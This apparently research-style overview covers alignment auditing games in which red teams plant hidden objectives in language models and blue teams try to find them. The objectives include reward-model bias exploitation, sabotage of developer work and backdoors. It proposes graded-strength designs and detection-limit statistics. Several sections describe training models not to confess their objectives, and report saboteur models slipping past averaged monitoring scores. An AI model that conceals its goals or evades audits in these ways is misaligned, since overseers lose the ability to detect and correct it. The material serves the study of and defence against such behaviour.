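# Auditing games with hidden objectives planted at graded strengths

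## What is a blind auditing game with a planted objective?

A blind auditing game tests whether an alignment audit can uncover an objective deliberately trained into a language model. An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of a model for tendencies that its developer did not intend, such as flattering users, sabotaging work or pursuing an undisclosed goal. In the game, a red team trains a model to pursue some objective and not to admit it. A blue team examines the model without knowing what was planted, then names what it thinks the objective is. A referee enforces the rules and judges the answer. Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted flaw a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies of laboratory biology.

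Most such games have used a single version of the objective. They show whether a blue team found that version, but not the weakest version it could have found.

### Why plant an objective?

An audit that finds no problems is reassuring only if it would have found a problem had there been one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, faced this issue when it audited Claude Opus 4 before release. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic posed the question as "Did our audit catch everything?"

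How much a clean audit report lowers the probability of a hidden objective depends on how often the audit finds one when it exists. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden objective and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nine in ten hidden objectives, a clean report lowers the probability that the model has one from 10% to about 1%. If the audit finds only one in ten, an identically worded report lowers the probability only to about 9%.

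A developer cannot measure an audit's success rate on ordinary models, because nobody knows for certain what objectives those models have. Planting an objective gives the developer a known answer to check the audit's findings against. Some games also include blank models, with nothing planted in them, to check for false alarms. In the trial round of *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), three of the five models were blank.

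### The 2025 game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a game, run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, that much later work starts from. Its planted objective concerns reward models, which are programs that score answers. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

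A reward-model bias is a feature of answers that the reward model scores too high or too low. A language model trained on those scores can learn to add an overrated feature whether or not it helps anyone. For example, *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* reports that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favoured answers with redundant spacing or made-up content.

The red team invented the biases for the game. *Diff Mining* (2026), a later paper on comparing models, counts 52 of them, all false beliefs about what reward models prefer. One is that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, even when it is unsuitable. Another favors needless decimal places, so the model may write that July has 31.0 days. A third favors film recommendations, which can appear at the end of an explanation of photosynthesis. Some biases encourage the model to leave things out. For example,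 answers about health supposedly lose points if they advise seeing a doctor. Another bias is that reward models give extremely low scores to answers that acknowledge flaws in this kind of training. Within the invented story, a model that pursues high scores therefore has a reason to keep quiet about doing so.

Marks and colleagues first trained the model on synthetic documents that described the biases as research findings. They then used example responses and reinforcement learning to make the model act on the biases and hide the reason. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later rebuilt the model on the openly available Llama 3.3 70B, replacing reinforcement learning with a simpler method.

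Both groups left a few biases out of the conversations used to train the behaviour, so the model could learn about them only from the documents. The rebuilt model exploited them anyway. This is the main reason to call the result an objective rather than a collection of separate habits. A habit of putting chocolate in recipes would not, by itself, lead a model to exploit a different bias that it had only read about.

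*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four human teams investigated the original model and three found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) contrasts the success of teams with access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and training data with the failure of the team that could only send the model queries. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) says that success relied heavily on samples of the training data. The game alone cannot show how much each kind of access contributed, because the one team that failed lacked both.

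Three wins are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If each team with full access had only a 37% chance of finding the objective, all three would still have found it about one time in twenty. More repetitions would narrow the range, but human auditors cannot replay a game once they know the answer, and Anthropic considers it close to impossible to recruit enough experts for statistically meaningful results.

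To get around this problem, Anthropic built an investigator agent, a language model that carries out an audit on its own with a given set of tools. Each run starts with no knowledge of the planted objective, so repeated runs can give a success rate, which four human teams could not provide. The agent solved the 2025 game in 13% of runs under realistic conditions, and in 42% when a further step pooled the findings of many parallel runs. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so it may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

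### How a red team plants and hides an objective

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. The red team collects texts for the model to imitate and adjusts the weights to make those texts more probable. In demonstration training, the texts are example conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour. In document training, they are documents, such as articles and reports, that describe the behaviour, and the model comes to act as described.

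Preference training uses comparisons or ratings of answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each example is a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses separate examples marked as good or bad instead of pairs. Both methods are suited to training a model to hide its planted objective. The red team questions its own model until its answers reveal the objective, marks those answers as bad and evasive ones as good, and trains the model on them. The usual measure of concealment is how rarely the model reveals the objective after this training.

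Sheshadri and colleagues combined these methods in AuditBench, a public collection of 56 test models, one for each combination of behaviour and training methods. They planted 14 behaviours, from constant flattery to a secret loyalty to one country's interests, using either demonstrations or documents. They then trained the models not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning or KTO.

Red teams seldom retrain all of a model's weights. They usually train a low-rank adapter, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes as

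W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

Here W is a matrix of original weights, which stays frozen. Training changes only B and A, two much smaller matrices whose size is set by the rank r. The constant α scales their product. The planted behaviour is then contained in an addition to the model that the red team can store separately, combine with other adapters, or multiply by a number smaller than one.

### What a blue team can do

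Black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. The simplest is conversation. In prefilling, the auditor writes the opening words of the model's answer and lets the model continue, which can get it past the point where it would otherwise deflect the question. In persona sampling, the auditor has the model write the user's next message or a third-person passage about the assistant. For example, before its concealment training, the replicated model wrote a user message asking why the assistant kept adding unnecessary decimal places. Training against confession mostly covers what the model writes as the assistant, so the model may still reveal its objective when it writes as someone else.

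White-box methods read or change the model's internals. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. The main tools treat these in different ways:

- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into a small number of active features, many of which a person can label, such as "chemistry terms".
- The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer, to see which words that layer already favours.
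- An activation oracle is a language model that answers ordinary questions about another model's activations.
- Steering adds a chosen list of numbers to the activations while the model writes. An auditor might use the average difference between honest and dishonest answers, and compare what the model writes with and without it.

Several of these tools can also be used for model diffing, which compares the suspect model with a reference, usually its own earlier version, to find what training changed. *Diff Mining* compares the two models' predictions word by word. On a model with the 52 planted beliefs, it found "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that one of the biases concerns. Diffing makes the auditor's task easier, but it requires a suitable reference model, which an outside auditor may not have.

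### One strength gives one point on a curve

Suppose a red team can set the strength of its objective, s. The simplest measure of s is the expression rate, the share of responses to relevant prompts in which the planted behaviour appears. Each auditing method has a detection curve p(s), the probability that it finds the objective at strength s. The method's detection limit is the lowest strength at which it succeeds with a chosen reliability, such as 80%, while keeping false alarms on blank models (those with no planted objective) below a chosen rate. A game with one model at one strength estimates only one point on this curve.

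Two methods can share that value and still differ at other strengths. For example, both might find the chocolate objective 90% of the time when chocolate appears in eight out of ten recipes. When it appears in one out of ten, the first method might still succeed 85% of the time and the second only 5%. A game played only at the higher strength would give them the same score, and a developer could reasonably pick the second if it were cheaper.

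Researchers also tend to discard model organisms that show the planted flaw only weakly, because they want to be sure that the flaw they are testing for is there. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and kept the seven that showed the behaviour in more than 50% of responses to trigger prompts and clearly more often than an untrained control. This is sensible for checking that a new method works at all, but it removes the models most useful for finding out where the method stops working. An objective that arises by accident may also be too weak to pass such a screen.

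One recent blind game provides limited evidence about weaker objectives. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two blank models. A human auditor, working with about 2,100 transcripts from an automated agent, classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's summary and average scores exposed only one saboteur, which was trained on examples from a model told to do as much damage as possible. They missed the two trained on examples from a model told to be subtle, although individual transcripts contained plain evidence against both. The three saboteurs also differed in their training data, and none had any training in concealment, so they do not form a single scale of strength.

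In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) compared training methods while holding quirk strength roughly constant. They used seven methods to train small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and tuned the training so that versions with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Quirks with higher expression rates did seem easier to find, but they were also different quirks, so the comparison cannot show whether the expression rate or the quirk itself made the difference. Szablewski and colleagues list among their limitations that they did not train each quirk at several matched levels of expression.

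Newer work has come closer to that experiment without carrying it out. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) weakened a planted medical bias in steps, moving the model back towards the original, and recorded how often the bias appeared at each step. The 163 models they used for auditing had all passed a threshold for showing their bias, so the auditor never tested the weakened versions below it.

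Two other studies did grade what they planted, though neither planted a hidden objective. *SteerCheck* (2026), a study of steering, includes seven artificial signals with strengths from 0.02 to 0.20. Its detection rule picked up only the strongest, so its detection limit lies somewhere between 0.15 and 0.20. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers at 11 settings of a term that penalises or rewards unequal treatment of two groups. Their simulated auditor only had to estimate how unequal the treatment was, whereas a blue team must first work out what to look for.

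## What makes a planted objective weak or strong, and how is its strength set?

A red team could weaken the chocolate objective in several ways. It could train the model less, so that chocolate turns up in one recipe in ten instead of eight in ten. It could limit the behaviour to desserts. It could also keep the frequency the same but have the model suggest a pinch of cocoa instead of a chocolate sauce. Each version might be harder to find than the original, but for a different reason, so the red team has to state whether it is grading how often the behaviour appears, where it appears, or how much chocolate it adds.

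### Seven meanings of strength

At least seven quantities could serve as the strength of a planted objective:

- Training dose: how much training towards the objective the model received, in examples, steps or learning rate.
- Expression rate: how often the behaviour appears when it is relevant.
- Breadth: the share of ordinary prompts that are relevant. Few users ask for recipes, but many ask questions whose answers contain numbers.
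- Severity: how far a single response departs from a normal one. Failing to suggest a doctor matters little when the user has a cold and a great deal when the user is vomiting blood.
- Generalisation: how far the behaviour extends to cases that the red team left out of training.
- Internal change: how far training moved the model's weights and activations, and in how many directions.
- Concealment: how rarely the model reveals the objective under questioning.

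The red team controls only the dose directly and has to measure the other six after training. The same dose can produce very different results, so it is a better measure of the red team's effort than of the objective's strength. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 small models, each with a hidden rule for deciding whether to recommend buying a car. The simplest rules depended on one fact, such as the car's year, and the most complex on a tree of tests four levels deep. With the same default settings and amount of data, DPO reached 95% accuracy on all 20 of the simplest rules but on only 7 of the 20 deepest.

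How often a planted bias appears in ordinary conversations is its breadth multiplied by its expression rate. Suppose one conversation in 100 asks for a recipe and the model adds chocolate to 80% of those recipes. The chocolate bias then appears in 0.8% of conversations. If one conversation in three involves numbers and the model adds needless decimals in 5% of those, the decimal bias appears in about 1.7% of conversations. The decimal bias has one-sixteenth the expression rate of the chocolate bias, but an auditor who reads ordinary conversations will see it about twice as often.

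Training can change two models' internals in different ways even when the models end up behaving alike. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes two ways of planting the same backdoor, a hidden rule that stops the model from refusing requests when the prompt contains a rare word. A low-rank adapter confines the change to a few directions in the weights, while retraining all the weights can spread it over many. The two versions may therefore suit different detection methods, especially methods that read the weights.

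Concealment can vary even when nobody trains a model to conceal its objective. Wang and colleagues planted three biases in a model that answers medical questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, and recommending low doses for Asian patients. They kept models that showed the age or race bias in at least 60% of relevant questions, or the gender bias in at least 75%. They asked these models to reason step by step. When the models chose the biased answer, their written reasoning openly used the patient's race in 79% of cases, the patient's sex in 44% and the patient's age in 9%.

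An investigator agent saw ten of each model's answers and could question the model further. It recovered the race bias best and the age bias worst, and its success correlated strongly with how openly the model's reasoning mentioned the bias (rank correlation 0.79). The correlation pools three different biases, so other differences between them may contribute. Still, models that expressed their biases at roughly similar rates differed widely in how easy they were to audit.

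### Measuring the expression rate

For a graded game, the expression rate is the most practical scale, because a referee can measure it without opening the model and an auditor's chance of seeing the behaviour depends on it. Wang and colleagues define it, in slightly different notation, as

r(M) = P[M(x) ∈ Y(x)], with x drawn from the trigger prompts

Here M(x) is the model's response to prompt x, and Y(x) is the set of responses that count as showing the behaviour. A second rate, r_c, uses the same formula on prompts that lack the triggering feature. For the age bias, these prompts describe the same kinds of medical case, but with an older patient. A model that recommends aggressive treatment to everybody would have a high r without having learned anything about age, but its r_c would also be high, which would show that the behaviour doesn't depend on age.

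Szablewski and colleagues measured how often the quirk appeared on 435 relevant prompts and on 1,000 general ones. Their trained models showed it on 0.14% of the general prompts on average, and no model they kept for the main analysis showed it on more than 1%.

The scale does not start at zero. Before any quirk training, one of their models already brought up submarines in 20.7% of its answers to military questions. The original model of Wang and colleagues already chose the most aggressive treatment for young patients 29.6% of the time, but a rheumatoid arthritis answer for women only 4.4% of the time. A simple correction is the excess rate:

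e = (r − r₀) / (1 − r₀)

where r₀ is the original model's rate. If training never removes the behaviour from a response that would have shown it anyway, e is the share of the remaining responses that training converted. The pass marks of 60% for the age bias and 75% for the gender bias then become 43% and 74%. Two thresholds that looked fairly close are far apart.

The rate also depends on the prompts. To test their rebuilt reward-bias model, Sheshadri and colleagues had Claude write 100 questions for each bias and told it to make the opportunity to show the bias obvious. The questions for the chocolate bias, for example, ask for recipes for hummus or French onion soup. A rate measured on these prompts may not match the rate in everyday use, so every version in a graded game should be tested on the same prompts.

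Damaged models can make the measured expression rate too high or too low. The classifier counts biases of omission, such as the one against recommending a doctor, as present when something is missing, so an answer about chest pain that breaks off after four words could count as an exploited bias. The opposite error can arise in an experiment by Wang and colleagues with plain DPO. Averaged over all settings, 43% of the responses from the models trained on the age bias contained no readable answer, as did 70% of those from the models trained on the race bias. The average expression rate was about 17% for both. That is lower than the original model's rate, and many of the models were broken, but someone who looked only at the 17% might take them for weakly biased models.

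### How the replication built its objective

Several of these quantities can come from separate stages of training, as in the rebuilt model of the 2025 game. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a new adapter at each stage, kept the earlier ones frozen, and added all the adapters together at the end.

The first stage, training on the synthetic documents, gave the model knowledge of all 52 biases. The learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵.

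The second stage trained the model to show the biases in its answers. For each of many ordinary prompts, Sheshadri and colleagues sampled six answers from the model, four with a hidden instruction to maximise the reward model's score and two without. A classifier counted how many biases were both relevant to each answer and present in it. They paired the two answers with the highest counts with the two with the lowest, and trained on the pairs with DPO at a learning rate 40 times lower than in the first stage. They reinforced 46 biases and held out five as a test, removing any data in which the classifier found a held-out bias to be relevant or present. The remaining bias is presumably the one against admitting flaws in training, which the last stage covers.

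The third stage used DPO again, this time to train the model in concealment. Claude devised questioning strategies to elicit confessions, which the model was then trained against. Claude was sometimes given the biases, and it sometimes wrote the start of the model's answer.

The second stage raised exploitation of both the trained and the held-out biases, and the third barely changed it. Confessions fell to nearly zero in 100 automated interrogations for each setting, even when the interrogator knew the secret. Persona sampling also stopped working, whereas the original model had revealed information about reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples when it wrote as the user and in 11.4% when it wrote in the third person. By that measure, the two teams' models differ in concealment, although both teams set out to build the same objective.

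Sheshadri and colleagues also tried plain supervised fine-tuning in the second stage, using only the high-scoring answers. This raised exploitation of the trained biases but lowered exploitation of the held-out biases below that of the model trained only on the documents.

They suggest that imperfect filtering is responsible. Suppose the classifier misses an answer in which a held-out bias was relevant but absent. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate that answer, including the absence of the bias. DPO trains the model on the difference between two answers, so if both lack the held-out bias, the model doesn't learn to omit it. The remaining difference is that one answer exploits more biases than the other, which is the general lesson the red team wants to teach. If this explanation is right, better filtering would narrow the gap between the two methods.

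### Is a weak objective still an objective?

A model that adds chocolate to one recipe in ten may be weakly pursuing high reward-model scores, or it may just have a slight habit of adding chocolate. The difference matters for a graded game because, if the strongest model has an objective and the weakest has only a few loose habits, the grades change what auditors have to find as well as how strong it is.

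Held-out biases offer a test. Let t be the exploitation rate on trained biases and h the rate on held-out ones, and let t₀ and h₀ be the same two rates in a model that has only read the documents. Then

g = (h − h₀) / (t − t₀)

measures how much of the gain carries over to biases that the second stage never reinforced. A value near 1 means that held-out biases gained as much as trained ones, and a value near 0 means that the model learned only the habits it practised. Plain fine-tuning in the replication gave a negative value. If g holds steady as t falls, the lower versions are weaker forms of one objective. If g reaches zero while t is still well above its starting point, they are only habits.

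Which of these would happen is hard to predict. Every preference pair in the second stage rewards exploitation, while any one bias is relevant to only some of the pairs, so a small amount of this training might teach the general rule first. But a specific habit, such as writing 31.0 for 31, may be easier to learn than a rule that connects behaviour to facts in documents. Sheshadri and colleagues measured held-out exploitation after each stage of training, not at several strengths of the second stage, so their results do not show which would happen.

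The test also has a weakness, because the documents describe the held-out biases and training on them may plant faint habits, all of which DPO then amplifies. A stricter test uses a bias that is new to the model. Sheshadri and colleagues showed the model several news articles, one of which reported a new preference of reward models, such as for bullet points, and then asked about a different article. A model that pursues reward should adopt the new preference more readily than the same preference attributed to a mathematician or an academic reviewer. In the original model, built on Claude Haiku, this difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. In the rebuilt model it grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped.

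The rebuilt model shows some internal evidence of a common mechanism. One sparse autoencoder feature was active when the model quoted country populations, added decimals, recommended films or urged the user to vote, and when it read the training documents. The same feature responds to chemistry and other technical text in the original Llama model, so it is not specific to reward-seeking. The five held-out biases are still better evidence of an objective in the full-strength model, but a weak version would have to pass the held-out test separately.

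### The dials and their side effects

A red team can weaken a planted objective by training on fewer examples or for fewer steps, lowering the learning rate, using a checkpoint saved earlier in training, adding ordinary data, reinforcing fewer biases, or scaling down the finished adapter. Each method also changes something besides the objective's strength.

Fewer examples provide less variety, so the behaviour may become narrower as well as rarer. If the red team repeats a small set to keep the number of training steps the same, the model may memorise the examples' wording. Training for fewer passes over the full set would avoid this repetition. These are inferences from how fine-tuning works, not measured effects on a hidden objective.

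Checkpoints saved during a single run provide a series of strengths with almost no extra training. But training usually ends with a period of small steps, which early checkpoints have not had, and all the checkpoints share any peculiarities of that run. Szablewski and colleagues trained a model to give false advice about baking cakes, using one recipe and three orderings of the data, and got expression rates of 23.0%, 24.1% and 29.7%. Each rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so some of the spread is noise, but a red team cannot assume that a recipe will produce the same strength twice.

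The useful range of learning rates is limited and depends on the training method. Wang and colleagues used rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ for DPO and from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ for supervised fine-tuning. With plain DPO, models didn't learn the age and race biases at low rates, and at high rates they repeated a single word or stopped after a few words. Almost no rates in between were usable. Adding a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer mostly fixed this, and raised the average expression rate from about 17% to 63% for age and 65% for race. A red team that varies only the learning rate may get a series of models that goes from having no objective to being broken.

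Dilution means mixing ordinary conversations into the training data. Wang and colleagues mixed the two in equal parts and found that the models picked up the style of the added conversations. One group of diluted models used bulleted lists in 11.1% of its solutions to maths problems, against 1.5% for the original model. In all six comparisons, dilution made the model's reasoning easier to tell apart from the original's. Training on the conversations alone, without the medical bias, had much the same effect. An auditor might take this change of style as a sign that something is wrong, so the blank models need the same conversations in their training. Dilution may also fail to weaken the behaviour. In one sweep over the fraction of poisoned training data, expression barely changed.

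Reinforcing fewer biases makes the objective narrower without making any one bias rarer. A model that exploits five biases 80% of the time looks weak if the auditor averages over all 52, but strong if the auditor happens to trigger one of the five, for example by asking for a recipe. Fewer biases also make the objective simpler, which can make it easier to recover. In the car-buying experiment, the rules of more capable models seemed easier to recover. Wang and colleagues noticed that this held even for an agent that saw only ten recorded answers and had no access to the model, so the model's capability could not be the cause. Simple rules are easier to guess, and they also damage the model less when it learns them. Once they controlled for the complexity of the rule, the correlation between capability and recovery vanished. A graded game avoids this problem by planting the same set of biases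 at every strength.

### Scaling the adapter

The most precise dial works after training is over. Let W₀ be the original weights and W₁ the weights after training. The red team can choose any point between them:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁ = W₀ + q(W₁ − W₀)

At q = 1 this is the trained model, and at q = 0 it is the original. If the red team trained a low-rank adapter, the difference W₁ − W₀ is the adapter's contribution, (α/r)BA, where r is the adapter's rank and not the expression rate. Setting q = 0.5 then means halving α. The direction of the weight change stays the same, and its size is exactly proportional to q. This gives the red team more direct control over the internal change than any other way of setting strength, and each new strength takes one multiplication instead of a training run.

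The behaviour does not weaken linearly as q falls. Wang and colleagues scaled one model with the age bias and measured its expression rate at several values of q. The rate was 0.72 at full strength, 0.74 at q = 0.9 and 0.76 at q = 0.8, where a straight line between the original model's rate and the full-strength rate would have given about 0.64. The test set had 50 questions, so the difference between 0.72 and 0.76 is two answers, well within the noise. The rate fell below the pass mark of 0.60 only at q = 0.6 and lower. The race and gender biases also barely weakened between full strength and q = 0.6.

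A red team that set q = 0.8 and called its model "20% weaker" would therefore be wrong by the measure that matters most to an auditor. Because of the plateau, most of the useful grades probably also lie below q = 0.6, while the main set of scaled models in this work stops at 0.5. The red team has to search for the q that gives each expression rate it wants, using smaller steps where the curve is steep.

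Scaling also repairs damage to the model. As Wang and colleagues moved the model with the age bias back towards the original, its accuracy on general medical questions rose from 82% to 97% of the original model's. Its reasoning, which had been slightly distinguishable from the original's, became indistinguishable. They recommend scaling for this reason, since they wanted models that show the bias but are otherwise normal. This complicates a graded game, because the models with weaker objectives are also less damaged.

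Wang and colleagues made 315 scaled models, but only 58 passed the thresholds for showing the bias reliably and only when triggered. Some of the other 257 probably failed because the full-strength version never learned the bias properly, but many must be the unaudited weak versions that a graded game needs. They have released their adapters, so others could recreate these versions and audit them.

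With the staged adapters of the replication, a red team could go further and scale each stage separately:

W = W₀ + Δ_documents + q·Δ_preference + c·Δ_concealment

Scaling the preference and concealment adapters together would weaken concealment along with expression. A model at q = 0.4 might then rarely exploit biases but readily reveal its objective when questioned. An auditor who simply asks could find the objective more easily than at full strength, so detection by that method would fall as strength rose. Scaling the adapters separately avoids this in principle, but the concealment adapter was trained to correct a model with the preference adapter at full strength and may not suit a model with a weaker one. It is safer to scale the preference adapter first and then train a new concealment adapter at each strength.

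### Damage and durability

Training a model towards a narrow goal can harm its unrelated abilities, and the extent of the harm depends on the training method. Among models that had learned the age bias, those trained with supervised fine-tuning kept on average 74% of the original model's accuracy on general medical questions, compared with 88% for DPO and 92% for scaled DPO.

Wang and colleagues found that damage to a model does not consistently make a planted behaviour easier to find, so an auditor's success on a damaged model cannot be treated as an upper bound. Among the models with the race bias, those that kept more medical accuracy revealed more of the bias, both in their reasoning and in a white-box tool related to the logit lens. Among the models with the gender bias, those that kept more of their general chat quality revealed less in the white-box tool. These are correlations, and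 the direction seems to depend on the bias. A referee therefore cannot correct for damage afterwards and has to keep it small and similar across strengths.

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from June 2026, reports that damage is widespread among published model organisms. The group tested three collections of these models, including AuditBench. Most models kept their scores on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, but they followed instructions less reliably and their preferences became less consistent. One AuditBench model, trained to defer to users, used its reasoning format correctly 56% of the time, down from 100% before training.

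Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. One of AuditBench's developers replied that the team had deliberately trained these models without reasoning, which probably explains the broken format, and that AuditBench's main results used other models. Another commenter pointed out that training a model to be poetic or humorous should make it worse at following precise instructions. The finding about consistency of preferences drew less criticism.

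The note's most important finding for a graded game is that some AuditBench models leak their training data. These models learned their behaviour from synthetic documents about a fictional AI system called PRISM-4, and 15.2% of their 18,584 responses mentioned that system or its fictional developer. In a sample of these leaks, 41% answered prompts unrelated to AI, and about half of those also described the model's hidden behaviour as if it were established fact. This means that about 3% of all responses revealed the behaviour in answer to an unrelated prompt. An auditor could solve the game by reading a few hundred unrelated answers, however rarely the model showed the behaviour itself. If a red team lowers the expression rate but keeps the same documents, an auditor can still find the objective this way at every strength.

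Planted behaviour can also disappear, so a common test is to train the model on something unrelated, such as talking like a pirate, and see whether the behaviour survives. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes this test on models with a planted backdoor. Pirate training stopped the backdoor behaviour in some models based on Llama 70B, although ordinary training in helpful and harmless answers had not. But the backdoor came back when the experimenters made the model stop talking like a pirate. A smaller model with 8 billion parameters kept its backdoor through both kinds of training, even at learning rates too high for practical use.

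A low expression rate can therefore mean either that the objective is weak or that it is strong but temporarily suppressed by something else in the training. An auditor who tries unusual prompts or fine-tunes a copy of the model would probably see different results in the two cases.

Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* raises the broader worry that model organisms are "shallow", since simple detectors can catch some of them and unrelated training can make others forget what they learned. The red team's training method seems to affect how shallow a planted objective is. Backdoors planted by retraining all the weights have tended to be more durable than those planted with low-rank adapters, and higher-rank adapters come closer to full retraining. But adapters are the easiest to scale, so a graded game involves a trade-off between durability and ease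 of scaling. The replication's rank of 256 is a reasonable compromise.

Durability matters even if the blue team never retrains the model, because concealment training is also further training. In the replication, exploitation survived concealment training at full strength. A version that exploits biases in 5% of relevant responses might not, and the red team would then send the auditors a model with no planted behavior left to find.

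### A five-rung ladder

The following design applies these points to the reward-bias objective. It is a proposal, and its numbers are targets rather than results.

All five rungs start from the same Llama model with the same document adapter at full strength, so every version contains the same facts and could reveal the same secret. The red team trains one preference adapter on 46 biases with DPO and uses it at full strength for the top rung. For the lower rungs, it scales the adapter down until the model reaches the target rate. It then trains concealment separately on each rung and repeats all the measurements.

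Each target is half the previous one, because nobody knows in advance at what strength an auditing method will fail, and halving covers a wide range with few models.

| Rung | Target excess rate on trained biases | Relevant responses for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once | Held-out responses needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 2 | 20 |
| 4 | 40% | 6 | 60 |
| 3 | 20% | 14 | 200 |
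| 2 | 10% | 29 | 680 |
| 1 | 5% | 59 | 2,500 |

The last column gives approximately how many responses are needed for an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that the model exploits held-out biases more than the documents-only model does. This assumes that the documents-only model exploits them 10% of the time and that each rung adds half its target rate, in percentage points. The replication used 100 responses for each of five held-out biases, or 500 in total, which is enough for the top three rungs but not the bottom two. More prompts about the same five biases would not fully solve the problem, because five is a small sample of the possible biases. The red team could build the ladder several times, holding out a different five biases each time.

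Before a rung enters the game, the referee should check the following on the finished model:

- The excess rate on trained biases is close to the target, on new prompts. Biases of omission and biases of addition should each pass separately.
- The behaviour is no more common on irrelevant prompts than in a blank model, give or take one percentage point.
- Exploitation of held-out biases is above that of the documents-only model.
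- The responses that do show a bias are about as severe as those on the top rung. Otherwise the lower rungs are milder as well as rarer.
- The model confesses equally rarely on every rung. No confessions in 100 interrogations is still compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, so a tight match needs more than 100.
- General knowledge, instruction-following and the share of unreadable answers are close to those of the blank model, and unrelated answers do not mention the training documents.
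- The expression rate changes by a similar proportion on every rung after a short course of unrelated training. A rung whose rate jumps upwards had a suppressed objective, not a weak one.

The blank model should go through the same three stages with harmless content: documents on another subject, preference pairs that reward no particular behavior, and training not to reveal some innocent fact. The documents-only model is a useful second control because it has been trained on descriptions of the biases but not rewarded for exploiting them. An auditor who reports a hidden objective in that model has mistaken knowledge of the biases for the goal of exploiting them.

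The targets may need adjusting. If the full-strength model reaches only 60%, the targets can start there and halve as before. The lowest target is more likely to be a problem, since the documents alone may push exploitation above 5%. The red team would then have to scale down the document adapter too, and the weakest model would differ from the others in its knowledge.

To test whether the method of setting strength matters, the red team should build rungs 2 and 4 a second time, using fewer training steps instead of a scaled adapter. If auditors find the two versions of a rung equally often, the expression rate is a good enough measure of strength for the game. If they do not, the detection limit depends on the training method as well as the objective.

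A rung that fails only the held-out check can be relabeled and kept in the game. Its model has habits, so the blue team's correct answer is a list of those habits, with no claim that the model is trying to please a reward model.

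## How is the detection limit of an auditing method measured?

Two older fields have methods for measuring the weakest thing a test can find. Clinical laboratories measure the smallest amount of a drug or hormone that a blood test can detect. Psychophysicists, who study how sensation depends on physical stimuli, measure how faint a light or sound can be before people stop noticing it. The laboratory method suits audits that end in a score, and the psychophysical method suits audits that end in success or failure. No published audit appears to have applied either method to a hidden objective planted at several strengths.

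### Audits that end in a score

A blood test gives slightly varying readings even on samples that contain none of the drug, so a laboratory starts by measuring blanks. Armbruster and Pry (2008), in *Limit of Blank, Limit of Detection and Limit of Quantitation*, define the limit of blank (LoB) as the highest reading to expect from a sample with nothing in it:

LoB = mean of blanks + 1.645 × SD of blanks

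SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the readings spread. If the readings follow a bell curve, 95% of blanks fall below the LoB and the other 5% cause false alarms. The limit of detection (LoD) also allows for the spread of weak samples:

LoD = LoB + 1.645 × SD of a low-concentration sample

A sample whose average reading equals the LoD will read above the LoB 95% of the time.

A simpler traditional method measures only blanks, usually 20 of them, and sets the detection limit two standard deviations above their mean. Armbruster and Pry object that this provides no evidence that a weak sample would give a distinguishable reading, and they quote an earlier criticism that the method "defines only the ability to measure nothing". The same objection applies to an auditing method tested only on blank models. Armbruster and Pry also recommend testing samples at the supposed detection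 limit. If more than 5% of the readings fall below the limit of blank (LoB), the supposed detection limit is too low, and the laboratory has to repeat the work with a stronger sample.

Suppose an investigator agent gives every model a suspicion score from 0 to 10. Blank models average 2.0 with an SD of 0.8, so the LoB is 3.3. If the scores of weakly trained models have an SD of 1.0, the LoD is 5.0. To convert this score to a strength, the referee finds the weakest version of the objective whose average score reaches it. If versions with excess rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% average 2.4, 3.1, 4.3 and 6.0, the detection limit lies between 20% and 40%. A referee who accepts 80% reliability can replace the second 1.645 with 0.842. The required score then drops to 4.2, which the 20% version exceeds, so the same audits give a lower detection limit.

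Suspicion scores may not follow a bell curve, because many harmless models could score zero while a few score high. The referee can then set the cut-off by ranking the blanks' scores. *Development of an assay of plasma neurofilament light chain* describes a test with 60 blank measurements, in which the cut-off lies halfway between the 57th and 58th lowest.

### The choice of blank models

Whether a planted model stands out can depend on which harmless models, or blanks, it is compared with. In the sabotage game, Treutlein and colleagues used two blanks that were less well behaved than the publicly released Claude models. One had extra training on internal Anthropic knowledge, and the other had further training on documents derived from Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should behave. Both misbehaved erratically in many transcripts, so average scores distinguished only one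 of the three saboteurs from them. All three would have stood out against the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the blanks also scored clearly worse than that model, so a threshold based on it would probably have flagged them too.

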